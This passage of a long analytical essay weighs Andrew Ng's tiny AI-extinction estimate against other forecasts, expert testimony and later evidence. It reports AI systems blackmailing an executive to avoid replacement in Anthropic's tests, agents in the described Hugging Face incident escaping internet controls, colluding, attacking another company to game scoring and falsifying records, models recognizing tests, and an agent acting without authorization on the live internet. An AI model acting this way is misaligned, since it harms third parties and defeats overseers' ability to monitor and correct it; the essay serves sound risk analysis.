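Even if all three of Ng's numbers were right, the calculation would leave something out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. The theory behind it may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

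P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ng estimated only the probability of extinction if his list of possible routes is complete. If there is a 1% chance that the list omits the real route, and a 1% risk of extinction in that case, this adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times his estimate. To keep the added risk below 1 in 10 million at the same 1% risk of extinction, he would have to be more than 99.999% sure that his list was complete.

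He had reason to be less sure, since he had conceded that the rogue system might not be one of the top ones. Bengio also described a route to losing control that Ng's three steps don't cover. Organizations may hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, until people have little oversight left. Other AI systems would have nothing to report, because no system would have escaped and people would have chosen each handover themselves.

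Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people had feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure that a physical theory is correct. Ord and colleagues concluded that the risks were larger than the official estimates but could still be very small.

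Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took part in the forum with Ng and found the same black hole example reassuring. She told Miller that her p(doom) for AGI was about the same as for other hypothetical, unproven risks, and suggested comparing it with physicists making a black hole. But the physicists could check their theory independently against cosmic rays, which have caused even more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years, and there is no comparable record for systems smarter than people.

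But the argument about omitted routes is easy to abuse, since it could also be used to add 1 in 10,000 to the risk of extinction from a new breakfast cereal. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticizes people who assign a probability such as 1% to an implausible claim without much new evidence, then rely on the high stakes to make their case. It argues that such a probability needs extensive argument.

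That is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the risk from AI is 1 in 10,000. But Ng's numbers need extensive argument too, and he supported each with only a sentence or two. The risk may be as low as he thought, but a three-line calculation can't justify confidence in a figure like 1 in 10 million.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had already published a much more detailed estimate of the same kind. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the danger into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it, and all by 2070:

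- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand the world well enough to gain power over people (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that people still find attractive to use (40%).
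- Some of these systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40%).
- The loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's result is about 500,000 times higher than Ng's. Carlsmith's first four steps, which end with AI systems seeking power and doing enormous damage, multiply to about 13.5%. That is 135 times Ng's nearest equivalent, his 0.1% for a system going rogue. For the remaining steps to disaster, Carlsmith had 40% and Ng had 1% × 1%, a factor of 4,000. So they disagreed more about whether anyone could stop a rogue system than about whether there would be one.

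Part of that second gap exists because Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity loses power, which people could survive, while Ng estimated the chance that every human dies.

### Whether long chains make a risk look too small

Yudkowsky argues that estimates of this type tend to be too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. If you split an event into enough steps and give each a modest-sounding probability, you can make almost anything look unlikely. People also underestimate how much the earlier steps should change their minds about the later ones, and they leave out other ways to reach the same result. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives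 the first few stages is evidently stronger than people thought, and is then more likely to survive the rest.

One surprise doesn't prove much, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. There is also good evidence for a bias in the opposite direction. In 1982, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes it less probable. Anyone who has read a vivid account of an AI takeover is open to this error, and multiplying the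 probabilities of the steps is a good way to correct it.

Soares argued in 2022 that people also choose the wrong outcome to split into steps. He thought humanity would need many things to go right to survive superhuman AI, while any one of several failures could kill us. If survival took six steps and each had an 80% chance, for instance, we would survive only about 26% of the time. The method thus makes whichever outcome you break down look less likely. A careful estimator would calculate the probabilities of both survival and disaster this way, because they have to add up to 100%. If they add up to much less, some of the guesses are too low.

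Yudkowsky's objection applies more to Carlsmith than to Ng, whose chain has only three steps. Ng's overall estimate is low because his individual probabilities are very small.

### What forecasters and researchers estimate

The main alternative to a calculation like Ng's is to average people's opinions, a method he distrusted. The most careful attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on various risks and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They spent months making estimates and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster ended up giving a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians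 were about 2% and 12%.

These superforecasters were among the more skeptical people to have studied the question in detail, and their estimate of the chance of extinction is still 38,000 times Ng's. But they earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a year or two, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Both groups also gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

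In a larger survey released in January 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause this at all was 5%. A different group of respondents gave a median of 10% for AI causing it *because people could not control it*, though this can't be more likely because the first question already includes it. This supports Ng's complaint, since the answers apparently depended on which scenario the question brought to mind.

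Estimates from individuals are even harder to compare, because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. In 2023, Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans, though not necessarily all, would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period.

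### Hinton's gut feeling

Hinton's estimate is probably the most often quoted. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives it as a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. When an interviewer asked him in July 2025 about a 20% risk in the next 20 years, he more or less agreed, but said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). The figure of more than 50% that Yudkowsky and Soares cite is Hinton's own impression, before he adjusts for the views of less worried colleagues.

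In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate," but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

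Hinton's reason for rejecting 1% was that humanity has never created anything smarter than itself, so we don't know what will happen. Even if nobody can make a sensible estimate, we should still avoid near certainty, and 1 in 10 million implies far more certainty than 10% does. This doesn't show that 10% is right, because a very wide range of other estimates also avoid extreme confidence.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research and that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton replied in an interview with the Guardian, recounted in Chinese in DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey a real possibility of something extremely serious. He said you would not get into a car if somebody told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

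Huang is right that the number isn't a scientific result, but governments often have to decide without one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers frequently have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. Hinton's gut feeling is therefore a reason to investigate, but neither it nor Ng's multiplication should count as a measurement.

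### What the others told the senators

Bengio gave no probability in his written statement. He acknowledged that nobody can be very confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory, but wrote that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one." One of his reasons was that developers train AI systems by rewarding them for good behavior and cannot check which goals the systems end up with. An advanced system might come to pursue the reward itself and take control from its operators to reward itself.

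Bengio still hoped that trustworthy AI systems could help stop a rogue one. He now proposed that several democracies fund nonprofit laboratories, so that if one laboratory's AGI went rogue, the others could use theirs to defend humanity.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the senators that building AGI without knowing how to control it would create risks "up to and including human extinction." He wanted developers to prove to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. Since "safe" is hard to define, he suggested starting with behavior that is obviously unacceptable, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. Any system that behaved this way would have to come off the market.

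Ng's method would fit such a regime quite well. Nuclear plant operators already list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. But they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves break, while Ng had to guess. Russell would also have made the developer do the calculation and convince a skeptical regulator.

The most pessimistic written statement came from Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) called extinction the most likely outcome if people build smarter-than-human AI before they learn to align it with human goals. He thought alignment might take generations of research. He also wrote that the AI systems of the time posed no existential threat, a point on which he and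 Ng could agree.

Ng also had allies in the room. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, complained that many people were loudly predicting the end of humanity with "minimal or no data." Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, argued that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks is to deal with the ways AI is harming people now (Data & Society, 2023).

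Russell told Miller that a number of participants put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. He found this disappointing. Ng had the opposite complaint, that money motivated much of the fear. But not everyone with a financial interest was dismissive. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) described the work on catastrophic risk that Mądry led at OpenAI.

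Russell refused to give a p(doom). He called the threat "a decision problem" rather than something to predict, like the weather, because people will decide what happens. The same objection applies to Ng's calculation. His second number depends on how much companies spend on detecting rogue systems and his third on how well governments guard their nuclear weapons, and the Senate could change both. But legislators still need rough probabilities to choose between policies, and they could use Ng's method to compare the risk with and without a particular safeguard.

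Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana who hosted the forum with Schumer, told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he hoped for a methodology to measure them, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Ng asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to write out realistic scenarios, estimate the probability of each and filter out unrealistic worries. Bourgon also suggested more money for the standards institute, to support research on testing models for dangerous capabilities. But he wanted the government to be able to stop a system's development if the results were alarming enough.

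## December 2023: the GPT-4 test and the bioweapon argument, against later evidence

Ng's estimate for the senators relied heavily on the idea that the leading AI systems of 2023 had already learned that people wanted them to obey the law. The following week, he wrote in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023) that he had tested this by trying to get GPT-4 "to kill us all," and was happy to report that he had failed.

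Ng made two main claims in this letter. The first was that the chance of AI accidentally wiping out humanity while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal seemed "vanishingly small." The second was that the danger of people deliberately using AI for harm, for example with a bioweapon, "deserves more study," although he had seen no evidence that AI would make such an attack much easier. Researchers have since tested parts of both claims.

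### The nuclear war function

Ng used a feature called function calling, which OpenAI had introduced that June. A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that checks the weather or sends an email, with a description of each. If a function seems useful for the user's request, the model produces text that names the function and gives any details it needs, and the developer's software then runs the function.

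Ng gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly trigger global thermonuclear war but actually did nothing. He then told GPT-4 to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are the biggest cause of them. He made "numerous attempts" with different prompts, but GPT-4 never called the function and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng also wrote on X that the technology would become "even safer" as safety research progressed, Thubron reports in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*.

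The test addressed a scenario that people worry about, such as the one in Bengio's essay where an AI designs a virus to fix climate change. The worry was natural for systems that know only what a programmer has spelled out. But GPT-4 had learned from a huge amount of human writing, and it evidently did not need to be told that people who want lower emissions don't want to be killed to achieve them. Ng's result counts against the version of the scenario in which the AI takes its instructions most literally.

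### What a failed attempt can show

Ng did not publish his prompts or say how many he tried, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The number matters because a rare event can easily fail to happen in a few trials. If an event never happens in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. After 30 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. To be equally confident that it was below 0.1%, the limit he had given the senators for a system going rogue, he would have needed about 3,000 failed attempts. Even that result would apply only to GPT-4 and to prompts like his.

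He also did not mention a control, such as giving GPT-4 an equally strange but harmless function to see whether it would call that one. If it never did, GPT-4 might simply have been reluctant to use odd functions, and its refusal to start a nuclear war would be weak evidence of how it treats harm. He could also have tried functions whose harm was less obvious than that of global thermonuclear war, since a badly specified goal is most dangerous when the harm is a side effect that is easy to miss.

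A single call to the function would have proved that GPT-4 was capable of choosing nuclear war, but the test could not rule out that possibility, however many times the model refused.

### Language models in war games

A few weeks later, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger test. The researchers simulated a world of eight countries over 14 days. In each run, the same language model made the decisions for every country. Each day, every country chose among 27 types of action, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not say that the world was a simulation. They ran each of five models 10 times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

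GPT-4 launched no nuclear weapons in its 30 simulations. The countries it controlled took more than 3,000 turns, though those without nuclear weapons could not have launched any. This is better evidence for Ng than his own test, because we know how many chances GPT-4 had and what the alternatives were. Claude 2 launched none either. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat launched them in between 0.1% and 0.2% of their actions.

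The fifth model was GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks. One explanation it generated was that many countries have nuclear weapons, followed by "We have it! Let's use it."

This result undermines Ng's explanation of why GPT-4 behaved well. He wrote that the models of the time were "smart enough to know" that they should obey the law and avoid doing harm. GPT-4-Base was trained on much the same text as GPT-4 and presumably had as much knowledge of laws and nuclear war, so knowledge alone was not enough. Developers also have to train a model to act on that knowledge, and they can do this badly. Other people can also undo the training, as Bengio told the senators about Llama 2. We should be cautious about the 7%, though, because Rivera and colleagues expected GPT-4-Base to give less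 precise answers, and some of its attacks may have been closer to random output than to decisions.

More recent models have not all been as restrained as GPT-4. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence. The models did not choose every escalation, because the game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

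*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice of eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crisis and war scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

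Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. A prompt that gets sensible answers in a few tries may therefore get a very different one on the next, so more detail about Ng's "numerous attempts" would be useful.

Still, these studies don't directly contradict Ng. A government's adviser can recommend a nuclear threat without breaking any law, and nuclear deterrence consists largely of such threats. Ng asked whether a model would start a nuclear war to achieve another goal, such as reducing emissions. None of these models controlled a weapon, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The realistic danger is that a leader takes a model's bad advice in a crisis.

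### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" were closer to Ng's. The researchers set up models from several developers to work as agents at a fictional company, with access to its email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan, though nobody had asked them to blackmail him. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway.

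Critics rightly called the scenario contrived, since the researchers had invented both the affair and the threat of replacement and had left the model few other ways to protect its position. Anthropic acknowledged that the setup was artificial and said it had not seen such behavior in real use.

The criticism is a good reason not to use the results to predict how often AI systems will blackmail people in real offices. But Ng's claim was about what models do by default, and the experiments show that models can depart from that default when their instructions or situation conflict with it. Ng's own test was at least as contrived, since it connected a chatbot to a button for nuclear war and then asked it about the climate.

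### Models that recognize a test

Another weakness of contrived tests is that the model may notice them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI systems being tested from 333 records of people really using them. They scored each model by how reliably it rated the tests as more test-like than the real conversations. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect performance 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

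The experiment measured what models can do when asked, not whether they think about being tested during an ordinary test or change their behavior because of it. Li and colleagues cite other research suggesting that some do. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs on some safety tests. Several groups have also altered the internal activity that models use to recognize tests, and found that the models then behaved differently on safety questions.

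A model that recognizes a test might behave well because it is being watched, which would make a result like Ng's too reassuring. The blackmail results could be too alarming for a related reason, if the models misbehaved because they recognized that nothing real was at stake. We don't know whether GPT-4 recognized Ng's test, but a stranger's offer of the power to start a nuclear war would have been a strong clue.

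### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems did real damage without anyone writing a story to provoke it. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents were working under reduced safeguards and that a model it used only for internal research was mainly responsible.

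OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how they might become dangerous.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they started looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Their aim was to fool a check on *how* they had solved their tasks, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

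This bears directly on Ng's claim that models obey the law by default. METR reports that the agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research on cheating and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Their developer had given them the fairly ordinary goal of doing well on a test, and they harmed another company while pursuing it. Apart from its scale, this is the kind of accident Ng considered so unlikely.

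The agents could go wrong more easily because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and told them to hack software. Going from that to attacking the wrong target is a much smaller step than going from climate policy to nuclear war. The incident is weaker evidence about the products that OpenAI sells to the public.

The incident is also relevant to Ng's claim that other AI systems would almost certainly expose or stop a rogue one. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Ng could fairly reply that these agents came from one company and that nobody had assigned them to watch each other, whereas he was counting on separate systems at many companies and universities. But the incident shows how badly this safeguard can fail when similar systems share a flaw.

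METR's own investigation is better evidence on how well AI can monitor AI. The investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, too many for people to read by themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI systems. The AI systems found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. They also missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, and METR warned that they were often unreliable. The falsifications METR saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scoring, not people, but a system with a lethal plan would have a much stronger reason to hide it.

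Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. People did cut them off, as Ng had argued in April 2023 they could, but only after the agents had been communicating for several days.

All of this is very far from extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and METR did not examine whether they would have been willing to do anything worse. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot." It is certainly a warning about relying on models to obey rules they understand, but it doesn't show how likely such systems are to try to kill people, or to be capable of it.

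### A second incident, at the UK's AI Security Institute

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out the agents, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, also while testing AI agents on a cybersecurity task. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters switched off, took the other two. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

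The programmer Simon Willison quoted the institute's technical paper on his blog. According to the paper, the attempts failed and caused no known harm, and it is uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real.

That uncertainty makes the incident hard to interpret. If the model thought it was attacking imaginary people in an exercise, it was not knowingly breaking the law, and the incident does not contradict Ng's claim about default behavior. But it would also show that a model can harm real people while believing it is playing a game, and that knowing the law does not prevent this. Either way, unauthorized action in about 8% of runs is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading models had become reliably safe by default, even though the actions were far less serious than anything in Ng's test.

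### Amdahl's law and bioweapons

Ng took deliberate misuse more seriously than accidents. He was sure AI would make building a bioweapon more efficient, but he pointed out that a search engine or a word processor would too. He cared about whether AI would make an attack *much* easier. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools available.

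To argue that the uplift would be small, Ng borrowed a rule from computer science. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a job faster does little good if the other parts take most of the time. If a tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Ng divided an attack into planning, experiments, manufacturing and the launch itself. He then supposed that AI helped with a step that takes 10% of the total effort. Even if AI did that step instantly, the other 90% would remain. A plot that would have taken 1,000 days would still take 900, making it only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast.

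The formula is correct, but the result depends on the 10%, which Ng gave only as an example. If AI instead doubled the speed of 80% of the work, the whole job would go about 1.67 times faster. If it made 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job would go more than five times faster. Ng wrote that he had seen no evidence that AI would have a huge effect on the entire process, rather than helping a little with some steps. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023, but it describes what AI could do then, and we cannot use Amdahl's law to predict whether it will stay true.

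### Speed and the chance of success

Amdahl's law also measures how quickly somebody finishes, while the main question about an amateur terrorist is whether he can finish at all. Suppose that an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and that a failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of getting through all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

If AI raises the chance of success at every step to 70%, the chance of getting through all five rises to about 17%. A modest 1.4-fold improvement at each step therefore makes the plot more than five times as likely to succeed.

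This works only if AI helps with every step, which Ng doubted. If AI raised the chance of success at just one of the five steps from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise only from about 3% to 4.4%. But help with one step can make a large difference if that step stops nearly everybody. A step's share of the total effort is a poor guide to how much protection it gives us. If AI raised a beginner's chance of getting past a particular technical problem from 1% to 50%, the plot would become 50 times as likely to succeed, even if solving the problem took only a tenth of the effort.

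Ng partly anticipated this. He suspected that if AI turned out to help attackers dramatically, it might do so by revealing specialized procedures that were not publicly known. In that case, he thought developers should remove such information from their training data. He also wanted companies that manufacture biological organisms to screen their customers more carefully.

Both ideas fit well with his support for open models. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is of little use once somebody can download the model and remove the filter. Nobody can recover information that the model never learned, although a sufficiently capable model might infer some of it from what it has learned. Customer screening works the same way whichever model an attacker has used.

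### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on uplift comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for producing a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to web search, which is almost exactly what Ng had asked about.

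The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

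Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was on a fairly basic task, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group also tended to get further on tasks they did not finish. Combining the results for all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled the chance of success or slightly reduced it.

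That estimate happens to match the step from 50% to 70% in the example above, but the trial doesn't support multiplying it over five steps to conclude that AI makes an attack more than five times as likely to succeed. For completing all three core tasks, the same statistical model gave a factor of only about 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. One possible reason is that the steps are not independent. A person's care and persistence may largely determine whether they get through all of them, with or without AI.

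The participants' experience also supports Ng's view that most of the work would remain. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a beginner what to do with their hands. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial also left out important parts of a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real terrorist would have a harder job, but might also be more skilled, work for longer than eight weeks and be better at getting useful answers from AI. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

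### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference in an experiment that involved no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the eight sets of problems allowed a comparison with experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

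The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. This suggests that the uplift could grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models don't improve.

The two studies' results are compatible because AI gave novices a lot of knowledge but much less practical skill, and an attacker needs both. Ng had roughly predicted this when he wrote that AI would help with some of the steps, though Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that he was wrong to expect only marginal help. It is unclear how long the practical steps will remain difficult, because both studies used models from around mid-2025 and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with the much more capable models of 2026.

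### The developers' precautions

Some AI companies did not wait for such a trial. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, had shown a notable uplift and contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, but had not established that it was.

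OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it released an agent for ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology under its own safety rules, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies were concerned about people with little training getting serious help with a weapon, which would be a catastrophic risk long before it was an extinction risk. Neither decision shows that AI has made a bioweapon attack likely, let alone one that could kill everybody. The decisions also rest on the developers' own judgment, and a skeptic could suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are, although extra security and blocked requests cost money and annoy customers.

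Ng and the companies agreed that misuse deserved attention, and they had similar, inconclusive evidence about it. But Ng wanted evidence that AI makes an attack much easier before he would worry a great deal, while the companies added protections because they could not convincingly rule that out.

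## Routes written out in detail since 2025

Ng asked for a sequence of steps from AI to human extinction, but in 2023 most people who worried about extinction left out the final steps. Several groups wrote much longer sequences in 2025. Researchers at the RAND Corporation examined whether an AI system could kill every human if it tried. Two other groups wrote stories in which one succeeds, and a group of academics described how people might lose power without any attack. A complete answer to Ng has to explain both how people lose control of AI and how all of them then die. These works tend to explain one much better than the other.

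### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, doubted that AI could cause extinction. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him, but that he had proposed a project to take the claim seriously. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. A collapse of civilization would not count, and they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

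Vermeer's team published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. It resembled the work Ng had asked Congress to fund in 2023, in which government agencies would write out realistic scenarios and filter out the rest. But Ng also wanted a probability for each scenario, and Vermeer's team doubted that forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers.

The team first considered three ways that AI might start a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, for example with faked data that look like an attack. Or it might break into the weapons systems.

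The team found "no plausible way" for a nuclear war to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone because people live too far apart, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. If the AI bombed the places that would burn best, the fires would still produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. A huge number of people would die, but some would survive and could rebuild. Ng had reached the same conclusion about nuclear weapons, but his reason was the safeguards around them, while Vermeer's was mainly that there are too few.

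Engineered pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so a pathogen would have to leave fewer than that to cause extinction. One that infected everybody and killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. To leave only 2,000 people out of eight billion, it would have to kill all but one in four million.

The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people. Four diseases that each killed 99% of the people who caught them would leave only 80 people alive if everybody caught all four. But a community that closes its harbor at the first news of a pandemic avoids all four. Ng's estimate for the Senate had a similar flaw, though there a shared cause would make extinction more likely rather than less.

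An AI would therefore have to find the isolated communities afterward and kill them some other way. By then the people who ran the power stations and data centers would be dead or in hiding, so the AI would probably have shut down. It would need many capable robots. The team could not rule this scenario out, but could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk.

### Making the Earth uninhabitable

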